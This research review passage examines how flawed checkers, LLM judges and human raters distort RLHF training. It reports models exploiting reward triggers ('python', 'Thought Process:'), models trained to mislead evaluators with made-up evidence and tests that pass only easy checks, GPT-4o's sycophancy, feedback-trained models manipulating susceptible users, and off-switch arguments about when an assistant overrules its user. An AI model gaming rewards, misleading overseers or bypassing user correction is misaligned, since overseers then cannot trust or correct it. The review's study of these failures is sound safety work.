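### When a model can learn to trigger an error

Wrong acceptances are more dangerous because a model can learn to produce them. The training method compares the responses to the same question with one another. If r_i is the reward of response i, its *advantage* is

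$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}},$$

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model gives four responses and only the first is right. A perfect checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so training reinforces the right response. If the second and third responses contain a word that the checker always accepts, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and training reinforces two wrong responses as strongly as the right one. Once every response contains the word, all the rewards are 1 and there is nothing left to learn from.

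This explains the plateaus, but Egashira and colleagues found a further cause of the collapse by reading the responses. A model that learned to say "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the sum as usual, whereas one that learned to say "python" wrote a short program and made up its output because it couldn't run the program. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers.

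To test this explanation, they measured how closely a phrase goes together with correct answers. Let S be the set of responses that contain the phrase, and A*(y) the advantage that a perfect checker would give to response y. The phrase's *conditional advantage* is

$$C=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}A^*(y).$$

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. The table shows four typical runs.

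| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct answers led to plateaus, while those associated with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers did little harm, because the model stopped using them as it learned to add. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model that learned it ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering.

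The checker's initial error rate therefore predicts the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepts near misses and halved its range of accepted errors by allowing near misses on only one side of the right answer. The results got worse, especially for OLMo. The outcome also depends on the starting model. A Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that error did not harm it.

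Occasional reliable checks can prevent some of the damage. Using the perfect checker in one step out of ten was mostly enough to ensure that progress was only delayed and did not plateau. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Language models as judges

Many developers check answers with a second language model, whose errors are natural rather than injected. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of such judges on 2,000 responses that people had marked as right or wrong, and showed each judge the correct answer. They then trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each of four judges, whose accuracies were 61%, 81%, 92% and 95%. Training with the two best judges clearly improved the model,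 while training with weaker judges could make it worse. Gupta and Joshi describe the result as a dividing line, with harm at 81% and below and improvement at 92% and above.

Four judges and one trained model can't establish a general threshold, but random errors would not be expected to do this much harm. Half of the benchmark's responses are right, so a judge with 81% accuracy has J = 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62, and under the theory of random errors the model should still learn. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to bias in the weaker judges' rewards. Their harder test, a set of 1,000 responses on which good judges disagree, fits this explanation. Only 29% of those responses are right, so a judge that accepted everything would score 29%, and the weakest of the four judges scored just 34%. Alternatively, the judges may have been less accurate on the training problems than on the benchmark.

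Models can also discover a judge's weaknesses on their own. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which 94% of the responses shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In experiments by Li and colleagues (2026), five of ten runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Training the judge to reject the known triggers prevented these collapses, but a new search found other triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

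A third experiment in the review injected eight biases into judges that score open-ended answers. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to exploit. Most of this evidence comes from one model family, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used Qwen.

### Correcting one bias at a time

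If developers know that a reward model favours long responses, an obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else this changes in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with a public reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in a response. They did four runs at each of three values of λ.

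| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia questions correct | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty made the responses shorter, as intended, but with λ = 8 the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where correcting one bias shifts the optimisation pressure onto another. They suggest that reward models give higher scores to a confident tone and that a length penalty removes phrases that express doubt.

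The experiment shows that the penalty caused the decline, but not that it worked through confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 from the drop in accuracy and only four from the rise in confidence. The researchers did not directly measure whether the trained models' rewards depended more on confidence. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 29–52% for trivia accuracy at λ = 8, and the changes at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

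A simple model shows how a correction can have such side effects. Suppose a response has a length L, a confidence C and a quality Q, all normally distributed across the starting model's responses. The true reward is Q, but the fitted reward is L + C + Q. By Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem, training then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the fitted reward, divided by β, the weight of the drift penalty. Removing L from the reward therefore changes average confidence and quality by

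$$\Delta C=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,C)}{\beta},\qquad \Delta Q=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,Q)}{\beta}.$$

If the starting model's longer responses tend to express more doubt, Cov(L, C) is negative and the correction raises confidence. If its longer responses tend to be better, the correction lowers quality. So the same correction can help one starting model and harm another.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses. If those responses come from other models, the test doesn't reveal these covariances. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a collection can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response. To tell them apart, a developer has to train or select with the corrected reward, then measure the true reward and the other features that might have changed.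 Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty for endorsing false beliefs would need the same test.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. Across all the responses in one test, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four most modern reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction. In three of them, the new bias was stronger than the original one. None of the 30 published studies of bias correction they surveyed had measured enough to show that its method removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.

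## Evidence from human evaluators and deployed systems

Researchers know every mistake a simulated overseer makes, but with real people they have to find the mistakes, either by asking questions with known answers or by checking whether people's answers are consistent. Consistency is easier to measure, so there is much more data on it.

### How often annotators agree

*Chatbot Arena* is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. *Search Arena* (2025) collected similar votes on chatbots that search the web. When three experts judged a sample of 100 cases, they agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Expertise and time don't necessarily increase agreement much. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts from the relevant occupation spent over an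 hour on each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Agreement was lower in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), where 50 people compared responses from HH-RLHF, an older public dataset, and matched the recorded choices 56% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one judge called a tie and the other did not.

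Agreement also looks much better after filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia and reports a Cohen's κ of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each pair had three to five annotators, and the researchers kept only the three answers that were closest together, then discarded any pair on which even those three differed widely. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so this kind of selection could make pure chance look like perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports κ values of only 0.27 and 0.39 for two similar datasets without such filtering.

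### Why disagreement isn't the same as error

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree. Annotators were clearly divided on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. One divisive prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither length is a mistake.

Three of the researchers then classified 50 divisive pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a role in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. Factual or other errors in a response played a role in only 14% and 24%. The researchers' agreement on these classifications was moderate (κ of about 0.6), but the results suggest that much disagreement comes from differences in taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers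 who discard such disagreement also discard the variety of people's values. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. If two annotators each independently prefer a confident but wrong answer 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time.

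### Asking the same person twice

Differences in taste between people can't explain why one person judges the same pair differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

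If all the changes were random slips, the rate of slips η would follow from

$$(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2=0.68,$$

because two answers match when both are intended or both are slips. The solution is η = 20%, which would multiply the number of comparisons needed by 2.8. Two different people with identical tastes and the same slip rate would also agree 68% of the time. The experts and users of *Search Arena* could therefore have had the same preferences and made many slips, or had different preferences and made few. Their rate of agreement can't tell us which. The estimate of η is rough, since it comes from ten people, and a change from a preference to a tie probably counts as a change too.

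In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated or similar questions in two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they found pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. Annotators' ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

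Some of this inconsistency may be systematic. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data more permissive, but leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may also come partly from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

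Wu's main experiment tested whether people notice when someone else changes their answer. After choosing a response, participants explained their choice on a new page that displayed it. On a fifth of the trials, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps and often gave reasons for preferring a response they had rejected. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

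Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer. But the swap came after the choice, when participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. The experiment therefore shows that people remember their choices poorly and that their explanations are unreliable, but not that the original choices were wrong.

Developers may not notice unreliable answers in their usual tests. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the answers in a training set, the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

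### Cycles in public votes

Xing, whose model of limited attention predicts that people's choices may not fit any set of scores, tested this on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots remained. For each pair e, let $\ell_e$ be the log odds that voters choose the first chatbot, $\hat\ell_e$ the closest value that a single score per chatbot can produce, and $w_e$ the pair's share of the votes. The *cyclic share* is the part of the pattern that no scores can explain:

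$$\frac{\sum_e w_e(\ell_e-\hat\ell_e)^2}{\sum_e w_e\,\ell_e^2}.$$

Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and used them to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was 4.2% in the real data. If a single score per chatbot generated the votes, a share this large would occur with probability 0.008.

The misfit is small in practice. After a rough correction for noise, using the best-fitting scores instead of the true win rates loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For an evenly matched pair, predicting a win rate about two percentage points too high or too low would lose the same amount.

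The result also depends on how the analysis treats ties, which were 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each chatbot, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes. Even if the cycles are real, they may come from pooling many users and prompts rather than from limited attention. The analysis covers only the pairs that Chatbot Arena chose to show. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that the standard choice model fails in comparisons between related versions of a chatbot. Xing noticed that such versions appeared in the strongest cycles, but no single cycle was distinguishable from chance.

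### What response times add

Xing's other case study uses a task where the size of the difference is known. In an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people made 31,854 choices between pairs of tilted bars, each time choosing the bar closer to a target angle. The experimenters set how much closer one bar was, in steps from 0 to 3.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, because the closer bar was on the left as often as on the right and people chose "left" about half the time whether the difference was large or small. A single response time was also a weak clue to the size of the difference, but it carried more information than a choice, at 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

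Repeated choices would show how reliably a person picks the better bar, but that reliability depends on the person as well as on the difference between the bars. For a difference of one step, logistic curves fitted to the participants' choices predict that the least sensitive participant would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94% of the time. A developer who saw only win rates could mistake the least sensitive participant's poor eyesight or lack of effort for a smaller difference between the bars.

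People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. One extra second of looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already going to choose. People were judging angles, so the results may not carry over to judgements of long texts, where a reader may answer quickly because they have missed the important difference.

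### Training a model to win human approval

None of these studies shows what happens when a developer trains a system on people's judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 150 hours of work by human evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after training.

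In the reading task, QuALITY, a model received a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a *task-specific* reward model, which had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study, or a *general* one, which had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, APPS, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed the problem's official tests, of which there were 34 on average. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so the researchers imitated one by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest official tests. They chose this rule because they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as one person's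 verdicts matched another's.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading tasks and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. They judged output on 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written it. They had three minutes for each reading question, although most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the story. They had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

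| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the model failing different questions. Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy hardly improved. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

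The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the models after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the condition, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people.

When the trained reading model generated arguments for a wrong answer, they included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the official ones. Wen and colleagues also trained control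 models on true correctness. These became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### A dispute about the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiments have a serious flaw. They inspected the code and found that it cut each story to about 480 tokens during training, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. In the critics' rerun with the general reward, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

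Chandna and colleagues then repeated this condition with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the same model and reasoning but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but the drop in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning.

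A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team says many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that it deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check it.

The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, and nothing they found casts doubt on the measurements of people's errors. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained. But the reading models were trained in a setting where neither they nor their reward could usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That setting resembles tasks that no overseer can check, so the result probably exaggerates the effect for tasks that an overseer can check. The programming result is more reliable. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short,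 and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

### Whether people catch the errors of newer models

Studies with newer models have mostly measured separate parts of this process. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluators' top rating, an increase of 48%. Misleading language also became more common. In a test of political neutrality, for example, weasel words rose by about 10% and unverified claims by 4%. The study measured what the models wrote but did not test whether it deceived anyone.

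*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared students' judgements of GPT, Claude and Gemini solutions to digital circuit problems with an answer key. On seven questions where no model matched the official solution, students judged the wrong answers correct 68% of the time. This is close to the rates of 65% and 70% for Wen and colleagues' trained reading models. However, the study had no untrained model for comparison, so the students may have made these errors because they find digital circuits difficult, regardless of how the models were trained.

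Outside the laboratory, many comparisons don't involve checkable facts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 cases from users' conversations and found factual claims in only 12 responses, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most errors. One user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. More time wouldn't necessarily fix that kind of error, because it comes from the user's beliefs.

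People catch some errors. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed votes on answers to research questions and found that people were less likely to choose a response whose citations didn't match its reference list. They also favoured responses with more varied sources, but not those with more citations. These are correlations, so voters may have been reacting to other faults that accompany mismatched citations.

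### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a deployed system is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, how recent its data were, and how it learned from users. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

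Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, which looked good, and an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new version. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have delayed a release. It released the model on the basis of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns.

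The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

An A/B test compares two versions fairly because users are assigned at random, but if it measures approval, it is subject to the same bias as training on approval. If approval is the sum of the true benefit and a bias towards pleasant answers, an update that lowers the benefit by 0.1 and raises the effect of the bias by 0.3 raises approval by 0.2, however many users take part. To detect the harm, a developer needs a measure without that bias, such as a check on whether the model agrees with false statements. Some harms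 also take time to appear. A user may be pleased when a chatbot encourages them to quit their job and regret quitting a month later.

User feedback was still of some use, as one of the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days before it decided to withdraw the update. The company concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including the thumbs signal, had each looked beneficial separately but together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, and memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's account doesn't show how the model would have behaved with only one of the changes. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics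 look good.

### Sycophancy in current systems and where it comes from

Newer models still give way to users. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, although the question contains no new information. The paper attributes this to training on human feedback, but it didn't compare the models with versions that lacked this training. Wu had 13 language models judge pairs of chatbot responses and choose one from each, then put them under explicit social pressure to change their choices. The median model did so 91% of the time. This rate may be so much higher because the pressure was stronger, or because a choice between two chatbot responses often has no clearly correct answer.

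It is less clear that human overseers prefer sycophantic answers. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, as summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). That result comes from existing comparisons, in which the responses differed in many ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead used responses altered to contain a particular bias. People chose the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, which suggests no preference on average, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human overseers with such judges could therefore introduce a bias that people don't have. However, people could average 50% by preferring sycophantic answers on some prompts and disliking them on others, and training can increase sycophancy on the prompts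 where people prefer it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a similar gap for personalised answers. When the researchers told a chatbot to use personal information wherever possible, people preferred its response 35% of the time and an impersonal one 49% of the time. Automatic judges chose personalised responses considerably more often than people did.

Overseers' working conditions could also bias their judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress or distressing material changes what annotators reward, perhaps making them favour emotionally intense responses. Suppose annotators choose such a response 45% of the time when rested and 60% of the time when under strain. If half of the answers come from annotators under strain, the overall rate is 52.5%, which reverses the majority verdict. Annotators who share the same strain may also agree with one another, so the usual agreement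 checks could miss the shift. This is still a hypothesis, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned an audit but have no results yet. They also note that most evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot responses.

### Which designs can identify a cause

To show that overseers' mistakes cause a system's bad behaviour, researchers need to change only the overseers' answers and then measure the behaviour against a standard that doesn't depend on those overseers. Each of the studies with real people does only part of this.

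| Evidence | What changed | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Only the occasion | People's answers are unstable | Which answer, if either, is wrong |
| Chatbot Arena votes | Nothing | One score per chatbot fits slightly too badly to be chance, if ties are left out | Whether attention, mixed tastes or similar models are responsible |
| Wen and colleagues | The training reward | Training on an imperfect reward made wrong answers more convincing to people | How much came from human error and how much from missing text |
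| GPT-4o update | Several parts of training | The new version was more sycophantic and passed tests based on approval | Which change was responsible |
| Students and circuit problems | Nothing | People accept many wrong answers from current models | Whether training made those answers more convincing |

Wen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of people's mistakes, because their control models learned from true correctness. But they replaced the whole reward, not just the mistaken judgments. A sharper experiment would randomly assign annotators to judge the same pairs either in a hurry or with enough time and tools to check the facts. Researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each set of judgments, give both copies and their reward models the full text, and test them against an answer key and with new evaluators. Any difference beyond the usual variation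 between training runs would come from the judging conditions.

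## Whether the overseer's judgement is the right target

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their chest feels tight when they climb stairs, that the tightness goes away when they rest, and that they think it's stress. One response agrees that it is probably stress and suggests breathing exercises. The other says that this pattern is typical of angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, and that the user should see a doctor soon. An overseer with no medical training, taking a minute to compare the two, picks the reassuring response 70% of the time.

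By the definition of "most preferred", the best policy gives the reassuring response. Calling this a failure assumes a different target. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several others, which differ in how the system would answer the user and in who has the final say.

### The overseer's actual choices

People can observe choices, which is an advantage over every other target. A developer who trains on recorded choices can publish them and check whether the system does what people chose. Training on what people "really" want first requires a theory of what that is, and a developer with a mistaken theory may overrule people who were right. Many questions also have no right answer beyond the choice itself, so no expert could correct an overseer who prefers silver necklaces to gold ones.

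The chest-pain case is different because the overseer would take back the choice if they knew what the symptoms meant. They wanted a true and helpful response but misjudged which one it was, so a system that follows their choice defeats their purpose. A defender can sensibly reply that developers should ask people only about things they can judge, and should hire cardiologists to compare answers about hearts. But someone, in practice the developer, then has to decide which questions people can judge and who counts as an expert.

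### Preferences that the system can change

A system can also change what people like, and so what they choose. For example, a user might rate a health assistant once a week for ten weeks, at first giving frank answers 6 points and reassuring answers 5. If the assistant is always reassuring, after three weeks the user comes to expect comfort, and from then on gives reassuring answers 9 points and would give frank ones 3. If the assistant is always frank, the user's tastes don't change.

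| Total over ten weeks | Always frank | Always reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as the user gives them | 60 | 78 |
| By the user's first standard | 60 | 50 |
| By the user's changed standard | 30 | 90 |

Training on the ratings as they come in selects the assistant that changes the user. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this formally by letting the system's actions alter the reward function. They compared eight rules for deciding whether the user's earlier or later standard counts. Every rule either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be very useful. Always using the earlier standard, for example, would rule out the manipulation in the table, but it would also rule out a music course that teaches someone to enjoy an unfamiliar style.

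In experiments with simulated users, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on user feedback learned to identify and manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when only 2% of users did so, while behaving normally with the rest.

A narrower problem is that an action may corrupt the feedback on itself, for example by editing the record of ratings. The learner can avoid this by taking one action and asking the overseer about another, drawn separately, so that the action it takes can't raise its own rating. This protects the record but doesn't determine which of a person's changing preferences it should contain.

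### What the overseer would choose on reflection

An overseer who had two hours and a medical guideline would probably pick the response about angina. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes Paul Christiano's design for an agent that aims at choices like this. The agent picks the action a that maximises V(a), which is how good its operator would consider a "upon reflection". Christiano, who also led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, calls such agents *approval-directed*. The overseer doesn't have to reflect on every action, because the agent predicts what they would say after a few hours' thought and acts on that prediction.

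The overseer judges the agent's actions, so nobody has to describe a good future in advance, and Christiano expects mistakes to be fairly mild. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes careless too, but it has no goal of its own that would make it resist correction. When the agent is unsure what the overseer wants, it can ask, since the overseer would approve of asking.

If the overseer's ratings show only which action is best, an agent may take a bad risk. In an example from Christiano, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back only 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to turning back and 0 to a collapse, driving still has an expected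 rating of 0.99, but the agent turns back because 0.995 is higher. Comparisons that record only which action was better have the same problem as the first scale, because they leave out how much better it was.

An approval-directed agent is also limited by its overseer. In chess it would play the moves that the overseer considers good, even if it could see better ones. Christiano answers that overseers should grow more capable along with the agents, using earlier agents as assistants. A worse problem is that an agent that searches for the highest predicted approval may find actions that the overseer would still misunderstand after hours of thought. Christiano proposes applying the approval test to the agent's internal steps as well, because an overseer wouldn't approve of a search for their own blind spots. A later reappraisal, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains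 the appeal of agents that avoid lying because their supervisors wouldn't want them to lie, but expresses doubt that Christiano's proposed way of training them would work.

Philosophers have argued about a similar idea for decades. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want them to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

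Critics of these *ideal-adviser* theories doubt that such an adviser always exists. David Sobel (1994) objected that the adviser would have to know what every possible life is like from the inside, but that some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Nobody can fully share the outlook of a person raised in a closed religious community while also remembering life in a big city. Connie Rosati (1995) argued that a person who had learned all this might have changed too much to speak for their former self.

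These objections barely apply to Lonnie and the chest-pain overseer, who need only one or two facts. Christiano concedes something similar about his own design. He worries that very long reflection could change a person's priorities, so he prefers to ask what they would say after a few ordinary hours at a desk. The objections are serious for questions such as how a city should grow, where the same person might reach different conclusions after more reflection, depending on what they read first.

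Whoever sets the conditions of reflection therefore partly decides the outcome. An overseer who spent two hours reading a cardiology guideline would make different "reflective" choices about chest pain from one who spent two hours on a website selling herbal remedies. Xing makes this dependence explicit. In the model of limited attention, the overseer judges by a criterion set by the principal, the person or company in charge. The target is the evaluation that the principal wants the overseer to apply after considering everything relevant.

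### The goal behind the choices

A system might instead treat every choice as evidence about a goal and then pursue the goal directly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave this idea its standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine receive the same reward,

$$R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta),$$

where s is the state, a_H the person's action and a_R the machine's. Only the person knows θ, which describes what they want. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it watches the person. It gains by asking useful questions, and the person gains by teaching. A cook who wants to pass on a recipe might slow down and exaggerate a step they would normally rush. If the machine expects such teaching when the person is simply cooking, it reads too much into each movement, and in the reverse case it reads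 too little.

MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* quotes a supporter's description of a machine that "knows that it doesn't know what we want". For such a machine, even a hand-written reward is only evidence of what people want. The score in OpenAI's boat-racing game showed that its designers wanted the boat to do well in an ordinary race, but the machine could have treated it as uncertain whether they wanted the boat to circle in a lagoon.

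Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to accept correction, as the same researchers showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be the value to the user of some proposed action. If the machine waits and the user blocks every harmful action, waiting is worth at least as much as acting or doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

Suppose a health assistant proposes to change the dose of a medicine. The new dose would be worth 4 points with probability 70% and would cost the user 6 points otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point on average, while waiting for a user who always judges correctly is worth 2.8. But if the user judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

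$$2.8(1-e)-1.8e=2.8-4.6e.$$

This falls below 1 once e exceeds about 39%. An assistant that assumes the user is wrong more often than that will act without asking. If it assumes an error rate of 70%, asking is worth −0.42, less than doing nothing.

The chest-pain overseer makes this kind of error 70% of the time. Given an accurate model of that error and of the overseer's desire for good health, a system would give the accurate answer. But a system that wrongly modelled the overseer as unreliable would overrule them just as confidently. The system's assumptions about people's goals and mistakes therefore determine the outcome, and its designers supply those assumptions unless the system can learn them.

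### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

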